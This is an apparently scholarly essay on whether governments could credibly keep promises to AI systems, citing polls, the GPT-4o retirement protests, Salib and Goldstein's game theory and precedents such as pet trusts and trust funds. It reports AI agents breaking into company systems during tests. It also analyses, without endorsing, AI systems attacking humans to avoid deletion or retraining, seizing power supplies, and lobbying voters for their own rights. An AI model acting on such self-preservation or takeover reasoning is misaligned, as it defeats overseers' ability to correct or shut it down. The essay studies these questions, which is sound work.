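Alexander and Caviola think that legislators are ruling out options before anyone knows whether they will be useful. An advanced AI agent may one day cause harm that nobody can trace to a careless person or company. If the agent could own money, a court could fine it, and the prospect of a fine might make it behave better. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have argued for giving AI systems property and contract rights. Alexander and Caviola also object that a legislature cannot settle by vote whether AI systems could be conscious.

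They take the dangers of AI personhood seriously. An AI system with property rights might accumulate great wealth, and a company could create millions of copies of a system that had the right to vote. They propose banning the specific things that worry people, such as AI voting or marriage between a person and an AI. They also think that today's language models probably shouldn't have legal personhood, so they disagree with the sponsors mainly about the future.

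Rost objects that none of the laws or bills includes a sunset clause, under which the law would lapse unless the legislature renewed it, or any procedure for reviewing new science. He suggests a ten-year limit. Supporters of exclusion would then have to get a renewal past every veto player, instead of supporters of AI status having to get a repeal past them. With majorities like 94 to 2, the renewal would probably pass, so the clause would make legislators reconsider the question but might not change the answer.

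### What the public thinks

The latest national poll with a direct question about AI rights seems to be Noble Predictive Insights' survey of 2,585 respondents for The Center Square, a news service, on 1–4 June 2026. According to The Lion's *Poll*, 77% of registered voters agreed that AI should always be treated as a tool controlled by humans, 11% thought advanced AI systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood, and 12% were not sure.

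Support was 11% among both Democrats and Republicans, so neither party has an obvious reason to take up the cause. It was higher among Black respondents (24%) and people aged 18 to 29 (21%).

Young people could become a constituency for AI systems if they keep these views as they get older. But they are the age group most hostile to the technology. In an October 2026 ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 65% of Americans under 30 said AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those 40 and over (The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

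Answers also depend heavily on how the question describes the AI. Noble asked about "advanced" AI systems and did not ask people to assume that these systems could feel anything. The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, asked about sentient AI in national surveys in 2021 and 2023, with 3,500 respondents in total. Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues report in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* that 38% of Americans in 2023 supported legal rights for sentient AI, and that one in five believed some AI systems were already sentient.

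The gap between 38% and 11% suggests that many people would accept rights for an AI system that could feel but doubt that any will. The surveys' years and samples also differ, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. Even people who would accept rights for such systems may not want them to exist, as 69% of Americans in the 2023 survey supported a ban on sentient AI.

In 2024, Noemi Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public about AI systems with subjective experience. The median estimate of the chance that such systems would exist by 2034 was 25% among researchers and 30% among the public. In both groups, more people supported than opposed protecting the welfare of such systems, but support was much weaker than for protecting animals or the environment.

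A politician who wanted to act on these surveys would have to show voters that a particular system was sentient, and scientists have no agreed test for that. Support that depends on sentience therefore has little political value at present.

### Did the 2026 incidents change opinion?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's technical report the following month. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had entered three organisations' systems during tests.

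In later polls, most Americans expressed worry about AI. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, including majorities in both parties. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll that put the share holding that view at 64%. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

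These polls cannot show how the incidents affected opinion, because a single figure from October does not show what people would have said in June. Tech executives also issued public warnings in September, which could have had the same effect.

Noble's poll took place before the public had heard about either company's incidents, so those incidents cannot explain why 77% wanted AI to remain a tool. The later polls also do not show that people were angry with AI systems themselves. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI threatening humans.

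Still, the incidents probably make it harder for legislators to propose promises to AI systems, since they can now expect an opponent to mention Hugging Face.

### Who speaks for AI systems?

A small number of researchers study whether AI systems have interests. Eleos AI Research, for instance, studies AI welfare, and Caviola runs a programme on digital minds at Cambridge. They mostly ask for research and caution, and few of them want legal rights for current systems. Because they are asking politicians to wait, politicians can easily agree with them or ignore them.

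Even fewer people campaign for immediate rights for AI systems. Robert Booth's Guardian article *Can AIs suffer?* (2025) describes one such group, the United Foundation of AI Rights, founded by a Texas businessman and his chatbot and led by three humans and seven AI systems.

AI systems may also benefit from a lawsuit brought by an animal rights group. The Nonhuman Rights Project is suing Utah over its 2024 law, which bars courts from recognising animals or AI systems as legal persons. The group argues that the legislature may not dictate legal conclusions to the courts. If it wins, Utah's judges might regain the power to recognise AI personhood as well as animal personhood.

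The opposition is broader and includes property-rights conservatives, religious conservatives, and some of the left. Move to Amend (2026), which campaigns to end corporations' constitutional rights, says that only human beings should have power, "Not corporations. Not AI."

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

The largest group to defend an AI model so far was its customers. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and many people liked its warm, encouraging manner. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made it flatter users excessively.

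On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Users protested on social media, and some described losing a friend. Within about a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that paying customers could have it back. A few days later he said the company would give "plenty of notice" if it ever retired the model.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which was probably several hundred thousand people given ChatGPT's size. Users protested and signed petitions again, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

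The difference between the two outcomes fits the test of saving and cost fairly well. The August protest was sudden and came in the same week as an important product launch, and OpenAI could end it by restoring a model it already had. By January only a small share of customers had not moved to newer models. OpenAI had also tried since August to make its newer models warmer, so fewer people had a reason to leave. Keeping GPT-4o had become riskier, because several families had sued the company, alleging that conversations with the model had contributed to suicides.

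The users were the beneficiaries in this case, so it is limited evidence of support for AI systems. Huiqian Lai studied 1,482 social media posts from the August protest in *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"* (2026). She found that people resisted losing the model because they relied on it for work or had an emotional bond with it, and that the lack of choice turned private complaints into a collective protest about rights, largely the users' own. Some users said they cared about what happened to GPT-4o, but they asked for continued access.

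A user's interests can also differ from the model's, if the model has any. Someone attached to an AI companion wants it to stay available and keep its personality, but the system might prefer to refuse some conversations or care about something unrelated to its users.

The users who campaigned for GPT-4o had some of the abilities that beneficiaries need to defend a promise. They noticed the loss at once, knew which company to blame and found each other online. But they could only threaten to cancel their subscriptions, and there is little sign that anyone made the loss an election issue. Their numbers were also likely to fall, because OpenAI decides which model new customers use first.

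### Developers as allies

AI developers have money, lobbyists and a direct interest in how governments treat AI. Ehrett notes that lawyers for chimpanzees never had this kind of backing, and he expects AI rights to attract far more capital.

The interests of developers and their systems overlap in a few places. Developers benefit when the public likes their models, and they oppose laws that would restrict the models or shut them down. They may also make legal arguments that resemble arguments for AI rights. In 2024, the family of a teenager who had been talking to a Character.AI chatbot before he killed himself sued the company. Its lawyers replied that the First Amendment "protects speech, not just human speakers". In May 2025 the judge let the case proceed but declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech.

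If the defence had succeeded, the company would have avoided paying damages, and the chatbot would have gained nothing it could use. A company can get most of what it wants through its own corporate personhood, so it has little need for its models to be legal persons.

On other questions, the interests of AI systems and their developers conflict. An AI system with rights might own what it produces, refuse work, or object to being retrained or deleted, and each of these would cost its developer money. Even keeping an old model available uses computing hardware that the company wants for a new one. A developer would benefit most from an AI system that can take the blame for an accident but can't make claims against the company. Maynard fears something close to this arrangement.

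Developers also disagree with one another. Anthropic describes the moral status of its model as "deeply uncertain". In November 2025 it committed to preserving the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, and to interviewing models before it retires them. Storing weights is cheap, so this promise is easier to fulfill than a promise to keep running every model. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, argued in August 2025 that companies should not build AI that seems to be a person.

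Rost reports that critics suspect talk of AI consciousness helps companies deflect regulation. This suspicion is a problem for people who want protection for AI systems, because those companies are their best-funded potential allies and also the least trusted.

### Could an AI system campaign for itself?

AI systems may not need an outside lobby if they can persuade voters directly. In the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI persuaded people more effectively than debate champions did. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. The donations matter because people can agree with an opinion without giving anything up.

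An earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in Science in 2025, tested how well 19 language models persuaded nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A campaign that relied on those methods would give its opponents false statements to publicise.

Neither study shows how people respond when an AI system argues for its own interests. Listeners usually discount a speaker who stands to gain, and here they would have another reason for doubt. *The Public Choice Problem of AI Rights*, published by Mises Wire, observes that designers have an incentive to optimise the appearance of an inner life. An AI system that describes its suffering movingly may be suffering, or it may have learned from human writing how to write a moving description, and people cannot tell which from the description.

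A campaign by an AI system for legal rights would also mobilise opponents, which is backlash in Patashnik's sense. In the ABC poll, 62% of Americans saw a high risk that people will lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI. An AI system that talked millions of voters into giving it these rights would seem to confirm that fear, even if its case was good.

An AI system could persuade many voters and still lose support overall. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it talks to one million voters and wins over 10% of them, gaining 100,000 supporters. If news of the campaign reaches 50 million other people and 1% of them become determined opponents, the system gains 500,000 opponents, or five for every new supporter. It could avoid this only by keeping the campaign secret, and the reaction would be worse if somebody found out.

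The developer would probably intervene first. A company that discovered its model lobbying customers without permission would have good reason to treat this as a safety failure and retrain the model. The law is also starting to restrict what chatbots may say about themselves. A New York law signed in October 2026 bars companion chatbots from suggesting to children that they are real people with emotions or opinions (Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Developers may find it simplest to train models to avoid such claims with everyone.

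An AI system is likely to do better when people with their own reasons make the case for it, or when it honestly answers questions others chose to ask, than when it argues for itself unprompted. The main exception is private conversations with users who are attached to it, because they already trust it and nobody else is listening.

### Voters pay little for being wrong

The Mises Wire essay applies public choice theory, the economic study of politics, to the status of AI. It starts from two possible mistakes: treating a system that can suffer as mere property, and giving legal protection and public money to a system with no inner life.

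An individual voter has little reason to avoid either mistake. If her vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding an election, and the wrong law would cost her $1,000, then voting for that law costs her a hundredth of a cent on average. Disagreeing with her friends may hurt her much more. She therefore loses little by believing whatever her political side believes, and evidence about AI consciousness is unlikely to prove her wrong soon.

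The essay expects small, organised groups, such as developers and advocacy organisations, to push for favourable rules for AI companions because they would gain a lot while each taxpayer would lose only a little, as with a tariff. So far the evidence points the other way. The laws that have passed all deny status to AI systems, and developers have not visibly spent much to stop them. The parties have not yet divided over the question, although that could change quickly if one of them took up the issue.

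If a state spends too much on protecting AI systems, the people who pay can vote, and journalists can add up the spending. Systems wrongly denied protection have no vote, and their developers largely control what they say to the public.

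## Would self-interest make people keep promises to AI systems?

Few people would defend a promise to an AI system out of sympathy, and no AI system can vote against a government that breaks one. People might still keep such a promise if breaking it would leave them worse off. In the Virginia Law Review article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, law professor Salib and philosopher Goldstein (2026) argue that this would be true of some promises to AI systems but not others. They use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses.

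Their argument concerns AI systems that pursue goals people do not share, can anticipate what people will do, and are roughly as capable as people. Such a system might win a fight with humanity but could not count on winning. The argument does not depend on whether AI systems can feel anything.

### The conflict game

Under current law an AI system is its owner's property. A company that finds its system has the wrong goals will want to delete or retrain it, and the courts and police would support the company. The system can foresee this, and it cannot achieve its goals once deleted, so it has a reason to disable people first.

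In the model, each side either attacks the other or ignores it. An attack is an attempt to disempower the other side for good, since anything less invites retaliation, and deleting or retraining the AI counts as one. The first number in each cell is the AI's payoff and the second is humanity's:

| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
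| **AI ignores people** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by leaving them alone. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving them alone. The AI does better by attacking either way, and the same is true for people. Both sides therefore attack and end up with 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers are invented, and the result depends only on how they rank from smallest to largest.

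Threatening to punish the AI for attacking would not help, because it already expects deletion.

### A right not to be deleted

Suppose the law forbids companies to delete AI systems. A company can still make the system work almost entirely for its benefit, and can give most of its computers to a newer model. People now choose between exploiting the AI and ignoring it, and the AI chooses between attacking and obeying:

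| | People exploit the AI | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI obeys** | 1,500 / 3,500 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

The right effectively transfers 1,500 from people to an AI that does not fight back. An exploited AI now gets 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by attacking, so it obeys. People get 3,500 by exploiting an obedient AI and 3,000 by ignoring it, so they exploit it. This peace depends on the exploitation, because the AI would do better by attacking if people left it alone.

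If attacking a side that does not fight back is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, perhaps because fighting destroys more, the original game is still a prisoner's dilemma, since 3,999 is more than 3,000. But no version of the right can produce a stable peace. For the right to work, an obedient AI must get more than 1,000 and the people exploiting it more than 3,000, a total of more than 4,000, and there is only 3,999 to divide. Salib and Goldstein conclude that a right of this kind is too sensitive to payoffs that nobody knows.

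The right loses its effect more gradually than this example suggests. If the right moves 1,001 to the AI, people get 2,998 by exploiting it, only 2 less than by leaving it alone. When no pair of choices is stable, each side is expected in game theory to vary its choice unpredictably, and with these numbers the AI attacks about one time in 500. If the 3,999 becomes 3,500, it attacks about one time in three. Even a weakened right is therefore much safer than a game in which both sides always attack.

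### Why a costly right is hard to believe

The other objection is harder to answer. Whatever the right gives the AI comes from people, as Salib and Goldstein (2024) stress in *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*. The more generous the right, the more people give up by keeping it, so they always have a reason to take it back, and a later legislature can do so. An AI that expects this will also expect people to attack it eventually, so it does best by attacking now. People who realise this will attack too, which puts both sides back in the original game.

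The balance of power may also be changing. If AI systems are becoming stronger, people may prefer to fight while they can still win instead of making larger concessions later. Salib and Goldstein call this a Thucydides Trap, after the historian who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on Sparta's fear of Athens's growing power. An AI system that understands the trap has little reason to trust a right that people granted when they were stronger.

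### Trade instead of gifts

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts. In their example, a seller has goods worth 1 to her and 6 to a buyer, and they agree on a price of 3. If both keep the bargain, each ends up with 3. Without courts, a buyer who takes the goods and does not pay gets 5, and the seller gets nothing. Each side expects the other to cheat, so they do not trade, and each is left with 1. If a court can make the cheater pay compensation and legal costs, cheating yields only 2, so both sides keep the bargain.

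A contract in which people and AI systems promised not to attack each other would be useless, because after an attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as computing time in exchange for the design of a vaccine. Both sides can also keep making these bargains indefinitely, while an attack happens once and ends all trade. If each side gains 3 per exchange, it will have gained 5,001 after 1,667 exchanges, more than it could get by attacking. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the elite could make its promise believable only by giving up power. Salib and Goldstein think trade could make promises believable without giving AI systems the vote.

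The AI would also need property rights, so that it could keep what it earned, and the right to sue people who damaged it or stole from it. Salib and Goldstein think political rights may be unnecessary. Foreign companies and immigrants without citizenship can enforce contracts even though they cannot vote, and few governments tax them heavily enough to make the contracts worthless, because that would end the trade.

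Trade makes peace possible but does not guarantee it. If one side is going to attack, the other does better by attacking too, so each needs a reason to expect peace. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest granting the rights early, before AI systems are dangerous, to show that people intend to cooperate.

They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. In one randomised trial, Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious conflict. A 1999 review they cite found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as finding the opposite. In all these cases both sides were human, and neither had much reason to think the other's work would soon be worthless.

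### Would reputation be enough?

If people kept their bargains with AI systems to protect their reputations, no state would need to promise anything. Filan raised this possibility in *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, an episode of his podcast on AI safety research. He pointed out that most purchases are too small to be worth a lawsuit, and that companies usually behave well because customers can complain in public.

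Salib agreed that reputation does much to make people keep promises, but argued that it works best when law backs it up. He asked Filan to imagine Apple with no way to enforce a large contract or to recover money taken by someone who had its bank passwords. An AI system is in this position today, since anything in its account belongs to the AI's owner. Salib also cited Robert Ellickson's *Order Without Law*, which describes neighbours who settle disputes by informal norms. Such arrangements mostly work in small, close communities where the same people deal with each other repeatedly, unlike an economy with billions of human and AI traders.

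This seems right, and reputation has another weakness. A company that cheats an AI system damages its reputation only if other traders hear about it and care, and the company may control whom the system can talk to.

### How patient do both sides have to be?

Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting, which Acemoglu and Robinson's model includes. They note that including it would, in general, only increase the number of exchanges needed. This is true up to a point. If δ is the discount factor per exchange, an endless series of exchanges is worth

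3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

At a discount factor of 0.999, the total value of trade cannot exceed 3,000, however long trade continues. It exceeds 5,000 only if the discount factor is above 0.9994.

How demanding this is depends on how often the two sides trade, which the model does not specify. If they trade every day, each must value a gain a year away at more than about 80% of the same gain today, which does not require unusual patience. If they trade once a week, the figure is about 97%. The discount factor must also account for the risk that trade ends, for example because a legislature repeals the AI's rights. If the rights have a 95% chance of surviving each year, a perfectly patient AI would meet the requirement with daily trade but not with weekly trade.

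Larger gains make the condition much easier to meet:

| Gain to each side per exchange | Exchanges needed to pass 5,000, without discounting | Discount factor must be above |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,667 | 0.9994 |
| 30 | 167 | 0.994 |
| 300 | 17 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 0.8 |

A cure for a cancer might well be worth far more than 3 on this scale. But a very large bargain is also more tempting to break and harder for a court to enforce, so Salib and Goldstein rely on small ones. Making many small contracts at the same time would avoid the problem, and Salib and Goldstein expect AI contract rights to make billions of agreements possible.

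Two other assumptions make trade look better than it should. The model gives an attacker a total of 5,000 however long it has already traded, as if the attack cancelled all its earlier gains. But people who have received a vaccine keep it if they later turn on the AI that designed it. Without discounting, peace therefore requires both sides to always expect at least 1,667 more exchanges, however many they have already made. Salib and Goldstein accept that peace depends on neither side knowing which exchange will be the last.

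The model also fixes the value of victory at 5,000, although the winner could go on using whatever survived. If the winner could earn 4 a day alone with everything it had captured, trade at 3 a day would never be worth more than victory, however patient the two sides were. Peace then depends on whether each side would gain more from trading with the other than from using the other's resources without it.

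### Will people have anything to sell?

Filan suggested to Salib that if AI systems improve much faster than people, both sides may expect a time when people have nothing to offer. People would then want to strike before that time, and AI systems would want to strike before people did. Salib told Filan that he should be "medium worried" about this. He agreed that if everyone could predict when war would come, it would make sense to start it now.

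His main reply is comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. In the article's example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, while an accountant would take an hour and charge $300. The lawyer should still hire the accountant, because doing her taxes herself would cost her $500 in lost earnings.

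An AI system that wanted above all to discover prime numbers might pay people to maintain its computers, even if it could do the job better, so that it could spend all its computing power on the search. Salib and Goldstein argue that such trade could continue long after AI systems surpass people at every task, because the more capable a system is, the more valuable the work it gives up when it does a minor job itself.

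The argument holds only if people do not need whatever the AI is short of. People do not need specialised AI chips to live, so an AI short of chips may want to hire people. But people do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of it would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

Filan raised two other difficulties. Wages could fall below what a person needs to live, and a very advanced AI might find it more trouble to explain a job to a person than to do it. Salib agreed that both could happen, but said his argument requires only that the end of profitable trade not be obvious to either side for a fairly long time.

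Comparative advantage also explains only why trading can beat not trading, while an AI deciding whether to attack would compare trading with taking. The lawyer gains by hiring the accountant, but she might gain more by stealing the accountant's house. Salib and Goldstein rely on the losses from fighting to make theft unattractive, and they suggest people could keep these losses high, for example with a system that would cripple advanced chip production after an AI takeover.

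### Humanity is not one player

The model treats humanity as a single player, as models of war usually treat each country. It therefore counts a promise as profitable if people gain in total, but governments do not decide that way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm and its customers gain 8 from a bargain with an AI system, while the workers the system replaces lose 5. The model would count this promise as profitable because people gain 3 overall, but the workers would have a strong reason to vote for a party that would ban such contracts.

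Firms that profit from trade with AI systems would be likely third-party allies. Like the hospitals that defended Medicaid, they would have money, lobbyists and a clear idea of what they stood to lose. But they would probably defend only the part of the law they used. A firm that buys research from an AI system needs the system to be able to sign a contract, but not to be able to sue the firm. Each firm would also like to escape its own debts to AI systems while other firms paid theirs.

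AI developers have more to lose, since they currently keep everything their systems earn. Filan doubted that anyone would pay to build AI systems that could leave and work for themselves. Salib suggested to Filan that an AI system could owe its developer a share of its revenue, perhaps 15% or 20%, until investors had received a hundred times what they put in. This might persuade developers, but it also reduces what an AI system gains from peace.

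Displaced workers would probably be the most numerous opponents. Their losses would be immediate and easy to trace, while the benefits of new medicines or cheaper goods would be spread across everyone. Salib and Goldstein mention the Americans left behind when companies moved jobs to China in the early 2000s, and they worry that AI could make people's skills obsolete within years instead of decades. They hope that new technology will also help people adapt faster, but even if it does, displaced workers will be able to vote before they have adapted.

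Politicians may also be less patient than the public. A government that looks no further than a four-year term can expect at most 1,461 daily exchanges worth 3 each, or 4,383 in total. On the model's numbers, that is less than it could get by attacking.

Salib and Goldstein cite a historical case that fits this criticism better than it fits their model. The Portuguese Inquisition seized the assets of wealthy merchants of Jewish descent, which damaged trade throughout the country. Portugal as a whole lost money, but the Inquisition kept what it seized, and the king and nobles could do little to stop it. Salib and Goldstein use the case to show why a trading partner needs legal protection against attack. It also shows that a profitable minority is not safe when those who gain from attacking it do not bear the losses.

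AI systems are not necessarily one player either. Salib and Goldstein argue that the first very capable system might act as one, even across many copies. But if several systems have different goals, one that has kept all its contracts could lose its rights because another attacked somebody. Salib and Goldstein expect people would override AI rights after a frightening attack, and offer this as reassurance to anyone worried about granting rights too early, but it would be much less reassuring to an AI system deciding whether to trust the promise. Salib told Filan that the two-player model without discounting is unrealistic and that he hopes specialists will build better ones.

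### Which AI systems would trade protect?

Trade is more profitable than war or leaving each other alone, but not necessarily more profitable than owning a system that people can easily control. If an exchange creates 6 in total, the owner of a controllable AI can take all 6, while a contract would leave the owner with 3. Salib and Goldstein accept that people would lose something by granting rights to weak systems, and they value that sacrifice as evidence of good faith. (They add that bargaining may sometimes benefit people more than control, even with a weak system.) But contract rights for these systems have the same weakness as the right not to be deleted, because people would gain by taking them back.

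Self-interest is therefore most likely to protect a system that can withhold valuable work or fight back. Even then, it protects the system better against losing all its rights than against smaller cuts. Suppose a government taxes half of the AI's 3 per exchange and keeps the money, so that people get 4.5 and the AI gets 1.5. The AI will still prefer trade to war if it is patient enough, so the government can tax it more than promised without provoking a war.

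The early scheming AIs that Redwood Research wants to bargain with are in a worse position, because all they can offer is to reveal their goals. Once they had done so, people would lose no future trade by breaking the deal.

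## What could stand in for votes, a lobby and public sympathy?

An AI system that has already given people what they wanted cannot protect itself by withholding future trade, so its protection would have to come from how people set up the promise. Six arrangements might provide some protection, and each has a precedent among beneficiaries who could not easily defend themselves.

### Human proxies

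An AI system cannot sign a contract, so a developer could instead sign one with people the system trusts. Cleo Nardo explains how this might work in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (2025) and credits the core idea to a discussion with Gabriel Weil, a law professor.

Suppose a developer wants a model to work safely and usefully from 2026 to 2028. It signs separate contracts with several people. Each person agrees to recommend publicly that AI systems cooperate with the developer, because a contract normally needs obligations on both sides. The developer agrees to pay each person if it can verify that the model kept its side of the deal and would spend the money acceptably. Each person then promises the model to spend the money as it asks. If the developer refuses to pay, the person can sue and spend the compensation in the same way.

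No court would enforce the promise between the person and the model, so the model would choose the people itself, ideally from several countries. Nardo gives 16 examples, mostly American, and regards that as a limitation.

The arrangement makes the promise more expensive to break by creating somebody who can sue. A government could take the developer's place, and a contract would then bind it more tightly than a statute. In the 1980s American regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising them lenient accounting rules, which Congress abolished in 1989. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the government owed the banks damages for breaking its contracts, even though Congress was free to change the law. A pensioner like Ephram Nestor, who had only a statute to rely on, could claim nothing. In the keep-or-break test, damages reduce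 what the government saves by breaking its promise.

Another weakness is that the proxies could keep the money. A commenter on Nardo's proposal suggested paying it to an escrow agent at the start, so that the proxies would only judge whether the model had met the conditions. The developer would have to provide the money earlier, but could invest it in the meantime. Katalina Hernandez, a lawyer who works on AI governance, asked what would stop a developer from bankrupting the proxies or settling with them quietly. She suggested trustees who would lose their own assets if they betrayed either side. Nardo now thinks most of the credibility would come from particular people's record of keeping promises, not from the legal arrangements.

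The foundation that Buck Shlegeris and his co-authors proposed would replace the individual proxies with trustees, who would not be allowed to break the law or endanger people to further a model's interests. A foundation can outlive its trustees, and models could learn about it from their training data. Shlegeris admits that it might be hard to bind the trustees legally, and that the United States may not be the best place to try.

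Pet trusts are the closest precedent. Every American state lets an owner leave money in trust for an animal, with a person who can go to court to enforce it. The hotel owner Leona Helmsley, who died in 2007, left $12 million for her dog, Trouble, and a New York judge cut this to $2 million the next year. Courts may honour a gift to a beneficiary that isn't a person, but only up to an amount they consider sensible. This limit would be a serious risk for an AI system that had bargained for a large payment.

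None of the four exclusion laws obviously forbids such contracts, because the proxy owns the money. But a later legislature could ban them, tax the payments heavily or make it illegal to hold money on an AI system's behalf. Stephen Fowler, another commenter, suspects that any major government would find the whole approach unpalatable. He also worries that a habit of bargaining with untrustworthy models would lead individual researchers to negotiate on their own.

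### Human co-beneficiaries

A promise could pay people as well as the AI system, so that they would lose money if a government broke it. Medicaid's payments to hospitals work this way. A government that broke such a promise would face organised opposition and, if enough people benefited from it, lose votes.

The formula a law uses to divide a benefit strongly affects whether other recipients become an AI system's rivals or its allies. Suppose a law sets aside 100 hours of computing time, with 90 for an AI system and 10 for university researchers. If the government removes the AI system, the researchers can hope to get its 90 hours. If the law instead gives researchers one hour for every nine that the system receives, they lose all their hours when the system does, so they have a reason to defend its share.

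A large group of co-beneficiaries can protect a payment, but Alaska's experience shows that this protection is limited. Since 1982 the state has paid almost all residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 1999 about 83% of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on public services. But in 2016, after oil revenue had collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, and each recipient got $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. The Alaska Supreme Court upheld the veto.

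An AI system's co-beneficiaries would be easier to tempt than Alaskans were. A government could offer to keep paying the people but stop paying the system, and most of them would probably accept. The formula can prevent this only until a legislature rewrites it.

### Dedicated funds

A legislature can also earmark money for a promise. American federal trust funds are the best-studied example. The Congressional Research Service describes them as an accounting mechanism for money earmarked for a particular purpose. They usually support long-term programmes funded by their users, as when fuel taxes pay for roads. About 40% of federal spending went through them in fiscal year 2012.

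In *Putting Trust in the US Budget* (2000), Patashnik asked whether politicians can use trust funds to bind their successors. His *Conclusions* (2000) rejects both the view that such commitments are worthless because any law can be repealed and the view that past commitments leave politicians almost no choice. Trust funds compelled politicians to honour long-term commitments. They let claimants speak of moral rights and often shielded programmes from ordinary budget control. In the test, this raises public disapproval and procedural difficulty.

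They were much worse at putting resources aside. If a fund collects 100 and pays out 80, the Treasury borrows the remaining 20, spends it on something else and credits the fund with government bonds, which are a debt the government owes to itself. When the programme needs the 20, the government has to raise taxes, borrow or cut other spending to repay it.

Patashnik concluded that such devices work best when they harness politicians' ordinary incentives instead of trying to override them. The Highway Trust Fund is a good example, because states, builders and drivers all wanted the roads. According to GAO's *Federal Trust Funds and Other Dedicated Funds*, Congress gave it $70 billion of general revenue in 2015, on top of its dedicated taxes. By contrast, the main taxes for Superfund, which cleans up toxic waste, fell on oil and chemical companies, and Congress let them expire in 1995. The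 fund had almost run out of money by 2003, but Congress did not restore the taxes until 2021 and 2022.

A fund for AI systems would probably look more like Superfund. Its natural source of money would be a levy on what a model earns for its developer. Supporters could then at least say that the model had paid in, as Roosevelt wanted workers to say about their pensions. Developers would have a permanent reason to lobby against the levy. The fund would also be hard to create. In 1980 Congress taxed the oil industry's windfall profits but refused to dedicate the money to an energy security fund, although 85% of respondents in a Harris survey favoured the idea.

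A later government could undo such a fund by letting the tax lapse or spending the balance on something else. Giving the money to a private foundation at the start would be safer, because the US Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property.

### Guardian offices

Some countries have appointed an official to speak for people not yet born. Such an official makes broken promises easier to notice, which raises public disapproval, and one with formal powers can also make promises procedurally harder to break.

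In 2001, Israel created a Commission for Future Generations inside its parliament, the Knesset. Its purpose was to prevent legislation that would harm future people, and it could also initiate bills (World Future Council, 2016). The only commissioner, the retired judge Shlomo Shoham, could comment on any bill he thought might harm future people, and could in effect delay a bill by demanding enough time to prepare an opinion. According to the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017), he rarely used this power to delay, and then only behind the scenes, because it antagonised everyone.

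His term ended in 2006 and the Knesset left the post empty. The Knesset's *Protocol No. 127 of the House Committee* (2010) records a November 2010 debate on a bill to abolish the post. Moshe Gafni, one of the bill's sponsors, complained that legal advisers, the state comptroller and the courts already restricted elected members enough. He also pointed out that the Knesset was breaking its own law by not filling the post, and argued that it should therefore repeal the law. Rachel Adatto supported him because the environment ministry had become stronger and many members now thought about the long term without help.

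Dov Khenin replied that politics has a structural bias towards the short term, and that the Knesset's research centre could supply information but not a point of view. Environmental groups and the national student union had prepared a narrower version of the office, and Shoham offered to give up the power of delay. But members resented the cost and the interference, and the Knesset abolished the post. In this case, non-enforcement preceded repeal and became an argument for it.

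Hungary's first ombudsman for future generations, Sándor Fülöp, led an independent office. Viktor Orbán's government, which had a large enough majority to write a new constitution, merged it into a general human rights office from January 2012. The ombudsman kept the title but became a deputy with narrower powers and, according to a poster by the research project Converge, a staff of four. Fülöp resigned that year, according to *The Role of the Ombudsman*, published by the human rights office (AJBH). Parliament still elected his successors. The government that replaced Orbán's in 2026 also has a constitutional majority and is rebuilding state institutions quickly, according to OSW's *Magyar's first 100 days in office* (2026). It could restore the old office or remove what is left without any other party's votes.

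The Welsh office has lasted longer. Wales passed its Well-being of Future Generations Act in 2015 and appointed its first commissioner in 2016. The commissioner can review how a public body treats future generations and make recommendations, which the body must follow unless it has a good reason not to. The office cannot block a law, so it gives politicians less to resent. It also has some outside users. Price reports in *A decade of safeguarding tomorrow* that a seaweed farm relied on the Act in its successful appeal against a short-term licence.

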